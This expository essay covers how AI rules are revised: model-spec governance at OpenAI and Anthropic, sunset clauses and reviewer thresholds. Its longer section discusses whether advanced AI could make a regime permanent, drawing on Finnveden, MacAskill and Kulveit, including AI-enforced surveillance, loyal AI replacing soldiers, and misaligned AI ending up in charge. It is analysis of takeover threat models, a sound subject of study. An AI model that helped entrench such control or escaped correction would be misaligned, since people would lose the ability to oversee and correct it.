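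In the model, a team can keep some of its members fully skilled without doing more work by hand. If everyone on a team of ten delegates 80% of their tasks to AI, each ends up with a skill of 0.11. If eight delegate everything and two delegate nothing, the team does the same amount of work by hand but keeps two fully skilled people, who could check the AI's work and retrain the others after a withdrawal. Those two would be slower than their colleagues, so a manager who judged everyone by output would soon end the arrangement. Since the model is theoretical, a company should measure its staff's skills before relying on it.

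### Laws with an end date

If a law expires unless legislators renew it, the task of assembling a majority falls to its supporters rather than its opponents. Jefferson wanted whole constitutions to expire this way, but Madison objected that every right would become uncertain as the date approached.

The case for expiry is stronger for rules about AI because legislators know so little about what they are regulating when they write them. A rule based on the models of 2026 may make no sense in 2030. But who benefits from expiry depends on the rule. If a permit to use AI in criminal sentencing lapses, the courts must stop using it until someone makes the case for it again, whereas developers are freed from a safety requirement when it lapses. Legislators could therefore put end dates on permissions more readily than on protections.

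Repeated renewals also increase the risk of losing a good rule. If the rule has a 90% chance of renewal each time, it has a 59% chance of surviving five renewals.

### Who may rewrite a model's rules?

AI companies write some of the most important rules about AI themselves. The Model Spec publicly describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should act and why. Neither company needs a legislature's consent to change its document.

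OpenAI and Anthropic revise the documents that set out how their models should behave in fairly similar ways. OpenAI has published a series of dated versions of its Model Spec since 2024 and reorganised it in October 2026. In 2025 it also surveyed about 1,000 people on how models should behave and changed some passages in response. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026, after asking outside experts and Claude models for comments, and said it expected to keep revising it. Each company decides which comments to accept, and outsiders can compare the published versions but cannot block a change.

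The people who control the company ultimately control the document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that generally elects most of the board. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. A board can replace the managers who approve revisions to the document, but this is a slow and indirect way to correct its guidance on how a chatbot should answer.

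The documents that set out a model's rules are much easier to change than the text of the US Constitution, where practice changes even though the text rarely does. But a model follows the new text only after further training, which may not carry over to every situation. A developer can also change what users experience without changing the document. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, changed which requests Fable 5 would answer without a new constitution. Anyone tracking how a model's rules have changed therefore has to check the model's behavior as well as the document.

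A strong argument for making AI deployments easy to revise is that people who can no longer reset their goals have lost some control, even if the system keeps doing exactly what they first asked. This follows from the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which describes control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Easy revision also matters because any document about AI behaviour is bound to contain some mistakes, and its writers need to be able to correct them quickly.

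But Chin and colleagues also stress that one group can be in control while another is not. If a company can rewrite a document in a day, a government or a large investor can press it to do so. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them. The administration would have had less reason to press Anthropic if the company had been unable to give way quickly, but the same rigidity would have protected a bad rule just as well.

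Requiring more people to agree makes bad changes rarer, but it can also block good ones. Suppose that each reviewer independently approves 20% of bad changes and 90% of good ones:

| Who must approve | Bad changes that pass | Good changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three reviewers | 10% | 97% |
| All three reviewers | 0.8% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two out of three reviewers stops more bad changes and accepts more good ones than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly all bad changes but also rejects more than a quarter of the good ones. The gain depends on the reviewers judging separately, so three executives who report to the same person would add little to the judgment of one.

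A company could use different procedures for adding restrictions and removing protections. It might let one person add a restriction in an emergency, but the restriction would lapse after 90 days unless two of three reviewers confirmed it. Removing a protection could require approval from all three reviewers, at least one of them from outside the company, and a period of public notice. The company would then need someone to decide which changes count as removing a protection, and anyone trying to avoid the procedure would first try to influence that person.

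## Could advanced AI make an arrangement permanent?

Ways of revising or withdrawing an AI system help only while somebody can still use them. So far, people have usually had another chance to change their institutions. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. But some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove what ended earlier regimes, so that one set of rules or values might last for millions of years.

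### Why regimes have ended

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2023 Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, discusses the main causes of change in institutions and their values. One is outside intervention, as when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies brought down the Aztec empire. Another is the death of leaders, because their successors have their own ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. New technology can also favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, a government's own soldiers may join a rebellion or decline to stop one.

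Death may do less to limit dictators' rule than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most would fall for some other reason.

### How AI might remove each cause

Karnofsky (2021), a proponent of the idea that advanced AI could make an arrangement permanent, called an earlier discussion of such lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”* and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues go into much more detail. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

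An institution would first store its founders' goals in far more detail than a document can hold. Nobody can ask the drafters of the Commerce Clause whether a farmer's home-grown wheat counts as commerce. But an AI could spend a long time learning exactly what the founders wanted, and later officials could ask it about new cases. This requires an AI that really adopts those goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the AI need not be smarter than people and a regime that had already banned competing AI could use very slow and expensive checks.

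The institution would also have to copy the goals faithfully, which computers do extremely well. Suppose it keeps five copies and each has a 1% chance of suffering the same error. If it goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is about one in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents would also protect the goals from any local disaster. The one-in-100,000 figure assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a mistake in the original, which every copy would share.

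Even perfect copies of an AI could drift from their original goals, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. For important decisions, the institution could restart the original version, describe the case to several copies in different ways and see whether they agreed. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could prevent them from encountering it, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. All this assumes that supervisors can recognise drift, perhaps by examining an AI's internal workings.

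A regime would get reliable enforcement by replacing soldiers, police and officials with loyal AI, which would leave nobody in those jobs to refuse an order. The regime might also watch everyone. In 2022, renting chips that probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. If computing became six times cheaper every decade, the slow end of the historical range, the bill would fall to about $20 trillion after 20 years and $3 trillion after 30. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building extremely destructive weapons or escaping into space.

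The regime must also have no outside rival. Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the great powers agreed to create it. They acknowledge that an alien civilisation might still defeat it.

They claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are more confident about storing information and suppressing opposition than about keeping an AI's goals stable.

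### How low the yearly risk would have to be

If an arrangement has the same chance of ending every year, a median lifespan of 19 years, which is the figure for national constitutions, implies a yearly risk of about 3.6%. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a yearly risk of about 0.07%, because a 99.93% chance of surviving each year gives about a 50% chance of surviving all 1,000.

| Yearly chance of ending | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
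|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 19 years | 0.4% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Getting from the first row to the third means cutting the risk by a factor of about 76, and removing most of the causes would not be enough. If succession, rebellion, new technology and foreign intervention each contributed a quarter of the original risk, eliminating three of them would leave a risk of 1.3% a year. The arrangement would then last 76 years on average and have about a two-in-a-million chance of lasting 1,000 years. The argument therefore holds only if all four causes almost disappear.

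The last row matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. Finnveden and colleagues expect the risk to be lower for an AI civilisation, partly because it could survive years without sunlight.

### Values that stop changing

In the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea of value lock-in, the point after which a society's guiding values stop changing. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the book's comparison of history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. One of MacAskill's examples is ancient China. A video about the book by A Happier World recounts that many philosophies competed there during the Warring States era, when Confucianism began. Confucianism later became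 the official doctrine and kept an official role, with interruptions, until the last dynasty fell in 1912. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similarly open period, which AI could end.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses its title phrase for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for much of civilisation's future, and predictably change how good that future is. Unlike "lock-in" in its usual sense, the term includes arrangements that powerful people could change but never choose to.

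The essay's main example is a constitution that an AI enforces. A dominant power trains the AI to uphold the text, gives it authority over military and police AI, and occasionally reloads the original version of the AI to check the other AIs. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Other routes to permanence in the essay depend on who holds power and for how long. Rulers might live indefinitely, or fill the government with copies of themselves. Jefferson's argument that constitutions should expire would then fail, because the people who had agreed to the constitution would still be there. A regime could also design new AIs, and perhaps children, to share its values, so it would have little need to watch them. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners might keep them permanently.

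A regime would not need all this at the outset. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If that risk stays at 20% in each period, the leaders are certain to lose power eventually, though because the periods keep doubling, they have an 11% chance of lasting about 10,000 years. If the risk instead halves each period, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, they have a 65% chance of never losing power.

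MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have created something like a permanent arrangement, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the founders' liberal values. He also estimates that this century will reduce the variance in how good the future might be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. That figure is a personal judgement unsupported by any calculation.

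### Losing influence without a ruler

People might also lose control of the future without anyone planning to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and people's spending then shapes what companies make. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them.

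If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken. Companies and countries that kept people in charge might fall behind rivals that didn't, so each decision to hand over more work could be sensible on its own. The government could tax AI profits and share them out, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst version, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", since people would have given up the economic and political power needed to reverse it.

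Their best evidence is that states living on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found a great deal of oil, and it remains a healthy one, which suggests that protections work better if people set them up before the money arrives.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also fight back against disruptive technology, as English textile workers did when they destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded protection from AI in 2023. Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions that they are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to stop it.

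But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that suppressing unrest can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while governments still need people to carry out their orders.

### When people and models learn from each other

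A society might also settle on a false belief that nobody set out to impose. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one AI, all estimating the same number from imperfect measurements. The AI learns from what people believe, and people learn from the AI. None of them realises that part of what they hear is their own earlier opinion, so they count it as new evidence.

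The result depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are 100 people, each gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of 12%, and the AI gives each person's stated confidence the same weight. One unit of confidence from the AI adds 0.12 units to each person's confidence, and the AI gets back 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44 units. Confidence grows with every round until new measurements hardly count. With weights of 9%, the AI gets back only 0.81 units, so the feedback dies out and the estimates approach the truth. The tipping point is where the number of people multiplied by the two weights equals one.

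Having millions of users would not necessarily push a group past the tipping point, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people usually trust each source less as the group gets larger. The proof shows that a group above the tipping point never reaches exactly the right answer, but an answer that counts as "false" in this strict sense might still be very close to the right one.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted a supposed expert that summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinion ended up near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, since the participants were all the same model, were told how much to trust the expert, and received no new facts.

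The researchers also studied about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 users and older GPT models over roughly a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models trained on recent human data narrow people's ideas, variety should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could examine.

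The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur. People may have used the new versions for different things, and someone who asks a chatbot about fewer subjects has not necessarily changed any beliefs.

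### Would the goals really stay the same?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but programmers keep altering it and it tends to decay.

Finnveden and colleagues can reply that no nation has ever been able to restart its founders and ask what they meant. That is a real difference, but restarting them would not settle every question. Two copies of James Madison who heard different accounts of the modern drug trade might disagree about whether Congress can ban home-grown marijuana. The institution could take a vote among many copies, or choose whichever option seemed least dangerous. Its decisions would then be consistent, but might not be what Madison would have wanted.

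Developers are also far from being able to fix an AI's goals in place, since Lindsey's team found that alignment training often generalises poorly. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is probably solvable with enough time. If nobody solves it, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so it would not be much comfort if this premise turned out to be false.

### Would rivals disappear?

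Hanson can easily imagine immortal AIs that go on competing. Hanson sees only one way a permanent ruler could emerge, which is for a single AI to improve so fast that it overtakes everybody else, and considers that unlikely. Schliesser points out that the scenario in which the great powers agree to create a dominant institution practically assumes world peace, and calls this utopian.

MacAskill's 2025 essay gives several replies. If AI accelerates its own development, a country with a small lead could soon have an overwhelming one. Rival countries might also sign treaties and build AI to enforce them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another, and several different systems might then last indefinitely. None of these is certain, but they mean the argument doesn't depend on world peace alone.

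Continued competition would make it harder to keep values stable. An institution can halt technological progress to protect its values only if it has no rivals, because a rival that kept advancing would eventually overtake it.

Schliesser also thinks MacAskill gives technology too much credit and institutions too little. Writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years, but it also let people express a huge number of new ones. The many philosophies of ancient China flourished when no single empire controlled the country. In Schliesser's view, anyone worried about value lock-in should therefore consider which institutions prevent empires and sustain different ways of life.

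### Commitments worth keeping

Some lasting commitments might be good. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to lock in a few rules permanently to stop someone from locking in all the others. His ideal is a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would be safe from catastrophe and could work out what they valued before doing anything irreversible.

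Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could itself become the permanent ruler. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except by a few approved routes, such as democratic votes. This would be better than an institution that nobody could change, but the approved routes must work in practice. Americans have made most of their large constitutional changes without Article V, the formal amendment process. An AI that faithfully enforced the Constitution's original meaning would have left Article V as their only route.
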